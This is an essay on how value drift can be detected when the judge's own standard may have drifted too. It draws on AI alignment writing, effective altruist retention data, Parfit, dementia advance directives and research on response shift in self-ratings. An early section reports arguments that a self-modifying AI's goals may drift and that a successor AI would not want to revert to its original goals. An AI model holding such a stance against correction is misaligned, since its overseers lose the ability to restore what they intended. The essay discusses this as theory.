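# Detecting value drift when the evaluator has drifted too

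## Why a drifting judge cannot see its own drift

Value drift is a change in the values of a person, a group or an AI system that did not come about through reasons they would accept. A generous person comes to see little point in giving after twenty years of rising income and richer friends. A charity that began by feeding the poor of one city ends up serving mostly its own staff. People often disagree about whether a given change counts as drift, since people also change their values by thinking and call that growing up. Anyone who wants to stay true to what they care about must first notice that something has changed, but the judgement they would use to notice it may have changed too.

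A value is whatever someone treats as important, both in choosing what to do and in judging how they have done. To judge, people need a standard, a line between good enough and not good enough, and they base it on their values. An evaluator is whoever or whatever judges whether values have changed, which may be the person in question, another person, an institution or an AI system. Evaluator drift is a shift in the evaluator's standard, so that the same thing gets a different verdict. For example, a teacher's standard has drifted if the teacher gives an essay a B in September and would give the identical essay an A in June. A value snapshot is a dated record of someone's values for later comparison, and the baseline is the snapshot or model that a given comparison uses.

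### A term borrowed from AI

The phrase "value drift" comes from discussions of AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. An early use appears in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a December 2008 post from a blog debate between Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Hanson, an economist. The post describes a badly designed AI that improves itself haphazardly, and some of the changes that make it more capable also alter its values by accident. Once the AI is clever enough to guarantee that further changes won't affect its values, they "freeze (forever)", but by then they have already drifted.

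*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system that alters the description of its own goals in the wrong way will spend its whole future acting against the goals it has now, which is a disaster "from the system's current point of view". After the alteration, however, the system judges by its new goals, and by those goals nothing has gone wrong. Peter Salib concluded, in a discussion of his draft *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that a successor AI that failed to share the original's goals "would not want to revert to the original".

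These arguments are about idealised machines. In a 2011 thread, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, readers objected that the arguments hold only for a system that has clear goals and pursues them consistently, and that this describes neither most humans nor most existing programs. That is a fair objection to the predictions, but the point about judgement assumes only that a judge uses the standard he has at the time, which everybody does.

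Effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good with their money and careers, borrowed the term "value drift" to describe people. A student who plans to earn money for ten years and then give it away, for example, would like to know whether they will still want to by then. The topic page *Value drift* on the community's web forum defines it broadly as change in the values of an individual or a community, including desirable change. Members often meant something narrower, a loss of interest in altruism or in their own movement, which most other people would call a change of priorities.

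### Conduct minus standard

The core difficulty fits on one line:

verdict = conduct − standard

Conduct is what the person does, and the standard is what the evaluator thinks the person ought to do. The verdict is zero if she meets the standard and negative if she falls short.

At twenty-five, a woman gives 10% of her income to charity and believes that 10% is the least someone in her position should give. She finds no gap between what she gives and what she thinks she should give, so she concludes, "I live up to my values." At thirty-five she gives 3% and believes 3% is the minimum. She examines herself honestly and reaches the same conclusion. Both times, it is true by the standard she holds at the time. Even if she checked her bank statements to the penny, she would still find no gap, because her standard has fallen along with her giving.

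Now suppose that at twenty-five she wrote her standard down. A second subtraction becomes possible, present conduct minus the recorded standard, and it gives 3 − 10 = −7. Those seven points come apart as follows:

conduct now − standard then = (conduct now − standard now) + (standard now − standard then)

−7 = 0 + (−7)

Self-examination gives her the first bracket. The second is how far the standard itself has moved, and to compute it she needs a number from ten years ago. Whenever her conduct and standard move together by the same amount, the first bracket stays at zero and the second contains the whole change. This need not be rare, because people often come to approve of what they find themselves doing.

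Other combinations mislead in other ways. The last three columns below are in percentage points.

| At thirty-five | Gives | Holds to be the minimum | Her own verdict | Conduct minus recorded 10% | Standard minus recorded 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has moved | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only her giving has fallen | 3% | 10% | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Only her minimum has fallen | 10% | 3% | +7 | 0 | −7 |
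| Both have fallen | 3% | 3% | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Only her minimum has risen | 10% | 20% | −10 | 0 | +10 |

If only her giving has fallen, she has lapsed and knows it, but her values haven't changed. If only her minimum has fallen, she may feel rather generous, because a standing order from her youth still pays out 10% every month while she now thinks 3% is ample. Her bank statements would show no change, yet her standard has moved as far as it did in the original example. If her minimum has risen to 20%, she accuses herself of failing even though she gives as much as ever. Guilt and contentment are therefore poor guides to whether her values have drifted, and so is conduct on its own. Detecting drift requires comparing her current standard with her earlier one.

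The example is simpler than most real cases because her standard is a number. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* opens with a passage in which Omohundro argues that objectives left implicit in a complicated program are unlikely to survive later modifications, so a system that wants to keep them must first make them explicit. Similarly, few people could state how much honesty or kindness they require of themselves, and if they never put that standard into words, they have nothing to compare their later standard against.

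### What the early counts counted

Around 2018 effective altruists began to put numbers on drift in their own ranks. What they counted was conduct.

In *EA Survey 2018*, Wildeford compared several ways of estimating how many people stay in the effective altruism community. One used a 2014 analysis by Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their income. About 5.8% of them stopped donating each year, which compounds to roughly 74% still involved after five years. Wildeford also matched email addresses across the community's surveys and found that 15% of the people who gave an address in 2015 used the same one in 2018. Finally, he compared the number of people who took the early surveys with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by then, which gave an estimate of about 60% still involved after four or five years. He thought the email figure was too low, because people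 change addresses, and the pledge figure was probably too high, because it extrapolates from a single year.

The figures range from 15% to 74%, which is a problem even for counting members, although the periods differ somewhat. The more basic problem for measuring value drift is that a member could drop out of one of these figures by ceasing to give, ignoring a questionnaire or switching email provider, none of which is a change in what they value.

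In *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, Todd (2020) declined to settle what value drift means and instead estimated a "drop out rate", the rate at which people both stop engaging with the community and leave the lines of work it commonly considers high-impact. For one sample, he and his colleagues went through the 69 names on the attendance list of a 2014 weekend retreat, starting from what they already knew about each person. About ten attendees (14%) had dropped out six years later, including one of the 24 people listed as speakers.

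Todd also went back to the best-known early count, in which a member of the community had sorted 38 of his acquaintances by dedication. Sixteen of them gave about half their income or did something equivalent, and five years later nine were still at that level, a loss of 44%. But a quick look at the other seven suggested that about three quarters had slipped to the level of a 10% donor. On that reading, only two of the sixteen had left altogether, or 12.5%. Both figures describe the same people over the same five years, and they differ because the evaluator applied a different standard for who counts as lost.

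Todd's definition also depends on what a community commonly considers high-impact work. If that changes between the first date and the second, a person who has not changed may count as having left.

A year later the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and other projects for the community, used engagement with those projects as its proxy. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* (2021) reports that 50–70% of the people who engaged in 2020 did so again in 2021, based on a rough match that relied mostly on email addresses. Among attendees of one online conference who said they worked for an effective altruist organisation, the figure was 95.3%, based on a manual check against several proxies. That figure is hard to read as a measure of conviction, because someone employed by such an organisation has reason to keep turning up even if their beliefs have changed.

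Counts of this kind can overstate or understate value drift. A donor who takes a pay cut to work for a charity may stop giving and be counted as a loss, even though her values haven't changed. That hardly matters to someone planning a movement's budget, who can still use the figures, but they don't show how many people's standards moved.

### What a written standard adds

If each of those people had written down and dated what they believed their duty was, someone could have compared their standards directly. In the giving example, the note from age twenty-five shows a shift of seven points that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

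The arithmetic cannot show whether the change was a mistake. She now gives seven points too little by her old standard, but by her new one the old standard was seven points too high. In the meantime she may have had a child who is sick, or found good evidence that most charities waste what they receive, and her younger self might have accepted either as a reason to give less. A commenter on the forum post *Against value drift* pointed out that a change of view that comes from research or introspection can look like drift to people who still hold the former view. Even becoming altruistic can look like drift to them.

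Suppose she finds the note herself. She reads it with the judgement she has at thirty-five, by which 3% is enough, and she may smile at it because she was young and had no mortgage when she wrote it. We would expect that reaction whether she had grown wiser or drifted. She is like Salib's successor AI, which can inspect the original goals but is not motivated to return to them.

The reading can also shift less noticeably. The note contains the words "10% of income". Suppose she earns 60,000 a year and gives 1,800, which is 3%. After tax, rent and childcare she has 18,000 left, and over the years she has come to think of that sum as her income. When she compares her giving in good faith with the note, whose wording hasn't changed in ten years, she finds no gap, because 1,800 is 10% of 18,000.

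A verdict can change because the conduct, the standard, or the reading of the record has changed. Writing the standard down fixes only its wording. To trace a changed verdict to one of the three, someone has to hold the other two constant or measure them separately.

### Who does the judging

The person herself is the obvious evaluator, because she is always present and knows things about her reasons that nobody else knows. But the standard she would use to judge her values may have drifted too.

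A group, such as a circle of friends, a congregation or a board of trustees, brings in standards other than hers. If her friends still hold 10% to be the minimum, they get −7 where she gets zero, and one of them will probably mention it eventually. If they have all grown comfortable and come down to 3% with her, they also get zero, and their agreement will seem to her like confirmation. Someone would then have to check the friends, and someone else would have to check that person, with no obvious end. A group can also drift as a whole, under the definition in *Value drift*. Trustees who ask whether their charity has kept to its founding purpose face the same problem as the woman, with the founding deed serving as their note in the drawer.

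The remaining candidate is an AI monitor, a system that compares a person's present values with a baseline and reports divergence. A monitor can keep applying the 10% from ten years ago through every change in her circumstances and her company. But somebody had to choose that baseline, and a software update can change what the monitor counts as "income", just as ten years of rent and childcare changed what she counts. Unlike a note in a drawer, the monitor may also change the values it is supposed to measure, because a woman who hears every week how far she has strayed from her younger self may begin to change in response.

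## When a change in values counts as drift

The woman can't tell whether to worry from the seven-point gap between her present minimum and the one in her old note. To tell growth from drift, she could ask what her younger self would have said, go by what she thinks now, or look at how she got from one view to the other.

### New facts or new values

Some of the gap may have nothing to do with her values. People work out what they ought to do from what they believe about the world. A standard can therefore move because the beliefs changed, or because the person now draws a different conclusion from the same beliefs. Write B for her beliefs and f for the rule by which she turns them into a standard:

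standard = f(B)

At twenty-five she believes that every pound she gives reaches the poor. Her rule is to give 10% of her income, reduced in proportion to whatever gets lost on the way, so her standard is 10%. By thirty-five she has read enough charity accounts to believe that only 60% arrives. Her old rule applied to her new belief gives 6%, yet she now holds that 3% is enough. The seven points divide like this:

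change in standard = (old rule on new beliefs − old rule on old beliefs) + (new rule on new beliefs − old rule on new beliefs)

−7 = (6 − 10) + (3 − 6) = −4 + (−3)

Four of the points come from something she learned, and she would have made the same calculation at twenty-five if she had seen the accounts. The other three come from a change in how she judges the facts, so these may be drift.

The division isn't unique. If her new rule is to give 5%, reduced in the same way, it yields 3% when 60% arrives. With her old beliefs, it would have yielded 5%. If we change the rule first and the beliefs afterwards, the rule accounts for five points and the beliefs for two. The news about waste lowers the standard by four points under the old rule and by two under the new one. Both calculations are correct, so even the share of her change that counts as learning depends on which rule the evaluator holds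 fixed.

Motives can shape beliefs, so the four points are also suspect if she went looking for wasteful charities because she was tired of giving.

### Asking the two selves

One test is whether the earlier self would have objected to the change. The test is appealing because the earlier self's standard predates the change, so whatever caused the change cannot have corrupted it. But the earlier self may be ignorant. In *Advance Directives*, an article about medical decisions for people with dementia, Carter (2022) recalls writing songs for a band at eighteen and feeling certain that life would be incomplete without trying a career in music. Carter later dropped the idea, partly from noticing how bad the music was. The eighteen-year-old would probably have called this a betrayal. Carter also describes a white supremacist who gives up his ideology when he sees data that refute its claims about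 race. His earlier self would have objected too, but few of us would say he had lost anything of value.

An obvious fix is to ask what the earlier self would say if he knew what the later self knows. This works well enough for the songwriter but less well for the racist, because taking in the evidence may stop him being a racist, and then it is unclear whether the answer is still the earlier self's. Unless somebody has kept a copy of the earlier mind, there is also nobody to inform, so the later self or an outsider has to answer for him.

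The later self's approval, the other obvious test, can't rule out drift, because a drifted self also approves of itself, as the woman who gives 3% does. This is a problem even though the later self knows more and has to live with the values. For example, a man whom years of propaganda have taught to love a dictator will sincerely say that he is glad to love him.

Some invented numbers show why a person's approval of their own changed values is weak evidence that the change was good. Suppose 98% of people whose values changed for good reasons approve of the result, as do 95% of people whose values drifted. If we start out thinking the two equally likely, learning that someone approves raises the probability of a good change only from 50% to about 51%. Disapproval is more informative. Only 2% of the first group and 5% of the second disapprove, so learning that someone disapproves raises the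 probability of drift from 50% to about 71%. This is a reason to take people seriously when they say they dislike what they have come to care about.

The two tests combine into four cases.

| | The later self approves | The later self disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would have accepted the change | Someone notices that two of her values conflict, thinks it over and puts one first. Not drift. | A young doctor wants to be less upset by suffering, succeeds, and at fifty wishes she could still be upset. Disputed. |
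| The earlier self would have objected | The songwriter, the former racist, the man who loves the dictator. Disputed. | Years of drinking have made a man indifferent to his friends, and he hates it. Drift. |

When a person's earlier and later selves agree about a change, neither disputes the verdict, although both could be mistaken. The difficult cases are those where they disagree. Calling the doctor's change drift overrules her earlier self, who planned it, while calling it growth overrules her later self, who found out what she lost by it.

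The other mixed cell is a bigger problem because it contains both the former racist and the man who loves the dictator. Each has an earlier self who would object to the change and a later self who approves of it. Any method that uses only those two verdicts has to treat the two cases alike, but almost everyone thinks they are different.

### How the change came about

The two men seem to differ in how their values changed. One responded to evidence, while propaganda wore the other down. On this third test, a change counts as drift if it came through pressure, habituation or fatigue rather than through reasons.

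One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum distinguished four ways a person's values can change. The person may weigh two conflicting values and choose between them, suffer a blow to the head, give in to propaganda, or adopt an opinion because it is high-status without noticing that this is why. The contributor thought the first was rare and suspected that propaganda or status actually causes most changes that look like it.

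Another contributor gave a real example. They worried that living in the San Francisco Bay Area was making them care less about extreme differences in wealth. They saw such differences so often that they had got used to them and no longer felt the old frustration, though nobody had argued them out of it.

A reader replied that the contributor's values had probably not changed, only the conditions they were responding to, because a person whose values had changed would not be worried. The contributor asked in response whether they would still value distant people as much as before if they felt that they valued them but stopped giving to them. I think the contributor has the stronger argument. Worry shows that some of the old standard survives, but a value can weaken before it disappears. The case is easy while the contributor still minds the change, because both their earlier and present selves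 object to it. If they stop minding in another ten years, only the earlier self will object, and the case will have moved into the cell where nobody can settle it by asking.

By then the contributor may also have a reason to offer. They might say they now understand that developing new medicines requires inequality, or that outrage never helped anyone. The same process would have changed their values, but they would now call it learning. The main objection to the third test is that the drifted judge also decides what counts as a reason. The woman who gives 3% can explain that people must look after their own families first. She considers this a discovery at thirty-five, though she would have called it an excuse at twenty-five. An outsider who judges between these two views has to rely on his own view of which reasons are good, and that view was also shaped by his history.

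The test also counts too many changes as drift. Many of the values people are most glad to have did not come from argument. The entry on *Transformative Experience* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love changes a person gradually, through a coffee and then a dinner, until, decades later, they have preferences and projects they could not have imagined at the start. Few people would call the changes in a long marriage drift, even though habit produced many of them.

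Still, an evaluator can check part of the history without deciding what counts as a good reason. One check is whether the concern about inequality faded before the contributor came across any argument against it. Another is whether the concern would return after a year in a town without billionaires. If both are true, habituation is the more likely cause. That still wouldn't show whether the original reaction or the dulled one was the better guide to how much inequality matters.

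### The case for letting values drift

Some people think this whole search is a mistake. One writer on these forums argued that worry about value drift is mostly attachment to present values and fear of change. People came to care about altruism because of conditions in their lives, and if those conditions change, they should be free to care about something else. We would find it troubling if racists arranged incentives to keep one another racist despite the evidence. On this view, altruists who arrange their lives to stay altruistic whatever they learn are doing the same thing. The movement needn't worry much either, because for each member who leaves, another will probably join.

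A critic replied that this is itself a value judgement. The argument depends on the unstated premise that a value isn't worth protecting if its causes could have been different. Every value has such causes, so the premise would leave nothing worth protecting, including the freedom to change one's mind, which the writer had appealed to. The writer answered that they were only observing that minds adapt to their surroundings. But that observation doesn't support the advice to let them adapt.

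The comparison with racists has the same weakness. It is persuasive because the reader already thinks that racism is bad and that evidence should count. Suppose some abolitionists move to a slave port and promise to remind one another every month of what they felt on the day they arrived. They too are arranging incentives against a change in their values, and most people would admire them for it. Whether it is good to resist a change seems to depend partly on which values are at stake, and therefore on the values of whoever is judging.

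The writer is right about one danger, though. A person who treats every departure from a baseline as damage will also resist learning anything.

### The Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who tries to settle the matter in advance. He will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and to regard her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

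She might refuse because she thinks his judgement has failed, just as you might refuse to give a friend a cigarette if he had once made you promise to refuse. But suppose he is calm and thinking clearly. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, even if the promise included a clause forbidding release. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, the troops should obey the later order.

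So the wife can consider herself still bound only if the man who asks is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit thinks she can reasonably believe this. On his account, psychological connections, such as memories and traits of character, join a person at one age to the same person at another, and these connections can weaken by degrees. When they have weakened enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self. The young socialist is then like someone who has died, so he can't release her from her promise.

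Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, found two problems with this. Parfit relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can waive it. But his account of persons also supports the principle that one self can't bind a different self by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was giving away land that someone else would inherit. So the more distinct the two selves are, the stronger the wife's duty to the young man becomes, but the weaker his right to dispose of the land.

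Beck's other problem is that the wife's connections to the young woman who promised have also weakened over some twenty years. If they have weakened enough, she too is a later self, and the promise no longer binds her. If they have weakened only partly, she keeps some of her obligation, but by the same reasoning her husband keeps some of his power to release her. Beck doubts that anyone could say whether the two cancel out.

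The wife's ageing is the more serious problem for detecting drift. The young man made her his evaluator because he expected his own judgement to change, but he seems not to have considered that hers might change too.

His instructions were also crude. He asked her to refuse "if I ever change my mind", which makes the earlier self's objection the only test. She would have to refuse him if he had grown fond of good dinners, but also if he had studied estates where the owners gave away the land and found that moneylenders had it all within five years. A more careful young man would have wanted his wife to distinguish between these cases. She would then have to decide whether his reasons were good, using whatever judgement she had by that time.

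### The contented patient

An advance directive is medicine's version of the Russian's document. In it, a competent person states what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In the best-known case, which Carter retells, a medical student named Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in what seemed to be a random order. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later asked his readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Should her doctors now let her die of a treatable illness?

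Dworkin thought that the directive should stand. In an earlier article, *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986), he argued that we respect people's choices because people have a right to shape their whole lives by their own values. He preferred this explanation to the idea that people usually know their own interests best. That idea would give directives little force, since nobody is a good judge of circumstances they have never been in. It is also wrong, or at least incomplete, because we let smokers smoke even when they agree that it is bad for them.

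He tested this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. Three versions of the case matter:

- He is in his right mind when he needs the blood, and he begs for it. Dworkin would give it.
- He is in his right mind and begs, but everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would still give it.
- An accident has deranged him and he begs, but he will recover and be appalled. Dworkin would withhold it.

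Dworkin treats the last two versions differently because of the man's capacity, not his regret, since he will regret the transfusion in both. A plea cancels an earlier decision only if the person making it is still in charge of his own life. Someone with serious dementia no longer is, so the last decision they made while competent remains in force. Dworkin admitted that this has "austere consequences", because respecting a patient's autonomy may then require refusing treatment that the patient pleads for. He allowed that there might be other good reasons, such as humanity, to give it anyway. He also required an actual past decision made with such circumstances in mind, rather than a guess based on the patient's old habits.

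In the table's terms, Dworkin counts the later self's approval only when the later self is competent to give it. This restriction is sensible but hard to apply to drift in general. Dworkin listed choices that contradict one another as a sign of lost capacity, and said that choices radically discontinuous with the person's earlier values are "perhaps" another. If we applied that second sign to healthy people, we would disregard the later self's judgment whenever its values had changed a great deal. The earlier self's judgment would then decide every large dispute by default, and the former racist's approval of having given up racism would not count.

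The law professor Rebecca Dresser has long sided with the present patient. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), she argued that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death. Her later essay, *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), gives her reasons. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would harm their well-being, and many people with new disabilities adjust better than others expect. Patients with dementia often adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value. Many will have forgotten the wishes behind their directives and will express other preferences through what they say and do. Dresser concludes that the law should limit what a directive can control.

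The legal scholar Nancy Rhoden replied that attending only to the present patient treats her as though she had never been competent. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* endorses this reply. The earlier self is also not always naive. In *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek (2022) describes a Dutch woman, under the name Mrs. Cornel, whose mother had spent her last twelve years in a nursing home with Alzheimer's and whose two brothers had also died of the disease. After her own diagnosis, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home and could no longer live with her husband. She confirmed it a year before her death, and a doctor carried it out in 2016. Mrs. Cornel had seen far more of dementia than most people who sign such directives, although only as an observer.

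Carter tries to get past the dispute by asking what the patient would think if she could reflect on both sets of wishes. The answer depends on which Margo does the reflecting. Margo as she was before her illness would repudiate her present wishes, because she signed the directive. Carter chooses the present Margo with the power of reflection added, and expects her to favor her present contentment and reject the directive. Carter grants that it is conceivable this Margo would also start to care again about the shape of her whole life, but sets this aside because the real Margo shows no such concern and will never recover.

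I don't think this solves the problem, because the answer depends on which Margo we start from, and choosing the present one already favours her. Carter's method is more useful when the directive includes reasons. If Margo refused resuscitation only because she didn't want to live with dementia, her present happiness counts against the refusal. If she also refused because resuscitation is violent and rarely works on frail people, that part of the refusal still stands, because nothing suggests that she has stopped minding pain.

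### When neither self is a competent judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience gives a reason to doubt the judgment of both the earlier and the later self. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like before having it and it also changes what she cares about. Her example is the choice of whether to become a vampire. As a review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the argument, a person who wants to choose rationally needs to know how good a vampire's life would be for her, but she can't know that until she is one. Asking existing vampires doesn't help much, because they judge their lives by the preferences they have as vampires.

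Having a child is a more ordinary case. A woman who values late mornings and long hours at work may, after the birth, prefer to get up early with the baby. Beforehand she can't imagine the life she is judging, and afterwards she judges it by preferences that the experience gave her. Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether someone who foresees such a change should choose by present preferences alone or also defer to future ones, and they think the question is especially pressing for effective altruists.

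Emily Walsh applies the idea to dementia, arguing that the disease changes how a person sees herself and that the resulting preferences are legitimate. A reply, *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* (2020), disputes her reading of both Dworkin and Paul. Even if Walsh is right that the earlier Margo was a poor judge of life with dementia, the later Margo may not be a good judge of what she has lost. A mother can usually remember what she liked about her old life, but Margo may have forgotten what her directive was meant to protect.

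Paul's argument has less force in the case of the woman who gives to charity. At twenty-five she could imagine giving 3%, because she knew people who did, and she thought it was too little. The claim that she didn't know what such a life is like is therefore a weak reason to overrule her earlier judgment. But a change can be transformative as a whole even if no single step is, as the Stanford entry says of love. A person going through such a change could approve every step before taking it and still arrive at values she would have rejected at the start.

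## Why memory and introspection miss the change

Someone who approves every step of a gradual change might still notice it by comparing how much she remembers caring about something at the start with how much she cares now. Researchers have studied this comparison for about fifty years, mostly to find out whether training courses and medical treatments work. They found two problems. A person's rating of herself can stay the same while its meaning changes, and memories of old attitudes are often wrong, usually because they resemble present attitudes too closely.

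### What can change behind a rating

Suppose a man rates his own honesty from 0 to 10. He gives himself a 5 one year and a 7 five years later. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three things that could have happened:

- **Alpha change.** He lies less than he did, and the numbers mean what they meant before.
- **Beta change.** He lies as often as ever, but he has spent five years in a sales office where everyone lies to customers, and it now takes less honesty to earn a 7.
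- **Gamma change.** He used to think that honesty included telling people things they would want to know. Now he thinks it only means not saying anything false, so the two ratings measure different things.

Researchers who use this typology accept a difference as alpha change only after ruling out the other two.

Health researchers later built on this typology to explain why patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes reported a stable or even improving quality of life. In 1999 Sprangers and Schwartz attributed such results to response shift, a change in what a person's self-rating means, and divided it into three types.

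Recalibration is a change in what the points on a rating scale mean to the person using it. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a patient who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the much worse pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. People's ratings of their own values shift in the same way. A woman may rate her courage at 7 until she gets to know a neighbour who once hid refugees from the police, and at 4 afterwards.

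Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of something counts. For example, a man thinks decency consists of honesty and kindness, and he rates himself 8 for honesty and 4 for kindness. If honesty counts for three quarters of the total, his overall rating is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. If he later comes to think that kindness counts for three quarters, his rating falls to 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5, even though he is as honest and kind as before.

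Reconceptualisation is a change in what a person takes something to be. To a young woman, loyalty to her brother means defending him against everybody. At forty she thinks it includes telling him that he drinks too much.

Recalibration is close to beta change and reconceptualisation to gamma change, while reprioritisation has no obvious counterpart in the older typology.

Vanier and colleagues revised the scheme because researchers had been using "response shift" to mean several different things. They say response shift occurs whenever the change in people's answers is not fully explained by change in what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation can each cause this discrepancy, but so can putting the questions in a different order, so a discrepancy alone doesn't prove that any of the three took place.

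Under this definition, what counts as an error in a questionnaire's results depends on what the questionnaire is for. Reprioritisation is, in the 1999 definition, a "change in the respondent's values". A surgeon checking whether an operation helped has to remove that change from the results, but it is what a person looking for value drift wants to find. The woman whose minimum for charitable giving fell from 10% to 3% would want to find that fall, even though it distorts any rating of her own generosity.

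### Rating the past again

One method for detecting recalibration came from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, yet in interviews they said that the programme had done them good. Howard's team suspected that the participants' idea of what counted as dogmatic had changed and that they were now judging themselves more strictly.

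The researchers therefore proposed a third rating, the then-test. Right after people rate themselves for the second time, they also rate how they were at the start, by their current standard. For example, a manager rates how fairly he treats his staff, giving himself a 6 in January and a 6 the following January. He then rates the first January again by what he now expects of a fair manager, and gives himself a 4.

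apparent change = later rating − first rating = 6 − 6 = 0

adjusted change = later rating − then-test = 6 − 4 = +2

recalibration = first rating − then-test = 6 − 4 = 2

On this reading, he has become two points fairer and two points stricter, so his own verdict stayed the same. The woman who gives 3% also saw no change in her verdict, but in her case both conduct and standard fell.

The calculation works only if the manager remembers correctly how he treated people a year ago. If he has just finished a course on fairness and assumes it worked, he may conclude that he was less fair before. If he thinks of himself as someone who doesn't change, he may give his past self the same rating he gives himself now. In the table, a negative memory error means he remembers himself as less fair than he was.

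| What happened | First rating | Later rating | Then-test | Real change | Real recalibration | Memory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He became fairer and stricter, and remembers accurately | 6 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing changed, but he assumes the course worked | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| He became fairer and stricter, but assumes he was always like this | 6 | 6 | 6 | +2 | 2 | +2 |

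The first two rows contain identical ratings, so nobody could tell them apart from the ratings alone. In the third row, the then-test misses everything that happened. What it measures in each case is

first rating − then-test = recalibration − memory error

which is one equation with two unknowns.

*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of patients who had knee-ligament surgery, acknowledges that no valid method exists for separating recalibration from faulty recall. It ignored any shift smaller than a tenth of the scale, which removes small errors of memory but leaves large ones. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* tried to correct the then-test for faulty recall among older hospital patients, and concluded that faulty recall probably does affect such ratings. The then-test also assumes that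 people rate their past and present states in the same way because they give both ratings within minutes of each other. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* studied how respondents arrive at their answers and, as its title indicates, found that the retrospective rating replaces one set of biases with another.

The distortion can be small. *Assessment of two different types of bias* found that medical students' then-test ratings of their performance before teaching were only slightly lower than the ratings they had given at the time, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Measuring progress from the then-test instead of the original rating changed the result by 3.3% on average. Students who saw their "then" and "now" ratings side by side reported slightly more progress still, possibly because they felt they had learned a lot and wanted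 the numbers to show it. These results are reassuring for someone evaluating a course, but less so for someone asking about a change over twenty years, who has more to remember and has had more time to form a story about it.

Even with perfect memory, the then-test has the present self judge the past self. This makes sense when the present self has learned what dogmatism is. But if the manager had spent the year among bullies, he would think his earlier self had been too considerate. His then-test rating would be higher than his first rating, which would show that his standard had moved, but he would probably take it as evidence that he used to be soft.

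### How people remember what they used to think

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a classic 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman. They asked high-school students for their views on busing, the policy of transporting children between districts to integrate schools. Later, the students discussed busing in small groups with others who shared their view and one person working for the experimenters, who argued strongly for the opposite view. The students tended to move towards this person's position. When they then tried to recall their original views, their answers were closer to their new views than to their old ones.

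Wolfe and Williams tested something similar with beliefs about whether spanking is effective discipline. Their first experiment used 128 students who had answered near one end or the other of a nine-point scale. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a text arguing for one side, chosen at random, then gave their current belief and tried to recall their original answer. Students who read a text against their own view changed their beliefs more than the others did, and the students' recollections tended to err towards what they now believed. How well they had understood the text did not explain the error. The difference between the two groups can't be explained by people's tendency to give milder answers the second time after an extreme first answer, because that should have affected both groups about equally.

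Changes over weeks in a laboratory may not resemble changes over years. *Recalling Attitudes* (Smith, 1982) used the General Social Survey, which interviews a representative sample of American adults. In 1982, interviewers asked people for their opinions on three topics and, right after each, what they had thought ten years earlier. Smith weighted the 1982 answers so that each generation counted as much as it had in the 1972 or 1973 survey, then compared the recollections with that survey's results.

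He also knew from earlier tests how often people gave the same answer when asked a question twice within about four to six weeks.

| Topic | Present view agrees with recalled view of ten years ago | Same answer given twice, four to six weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| School busing | 91.9% | 85.5% |
| Laws against interracial marriage | 93.3% | 86.3% |
| Communism, answers in two categories | 87.1% | 80.6% |

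If the answers are taken at face value, people agreed with themselves more across a decade than across a month. Smith attributed this to many respondents projecting their present opinion onto the past. He noted that asking the two questions back to back may also have raised the agreement.

Projection didn't explain all the errors. In 1972, 39.3% of white respondents favoured laws against interracial marriage. Ten years later the figure for the same generations was almost unchanged, at 40.5%, but 47.0% of them recalled having favoured such laws in 1972. As a group, they remembered becoming more tolerant when they hadn't. Their recollections about communism were worse. They overstated by 26.5 percentage points how many people had thought it the worst form of government, and they got the direction of the change wrong. Smith suggested that respondents might have been thinking of the anti-communism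 of the McCarthy years, two decades before the period he had asked about.

He also calculated that people's present opinions were closer to the real answers from the early 1970s than their recollections were.

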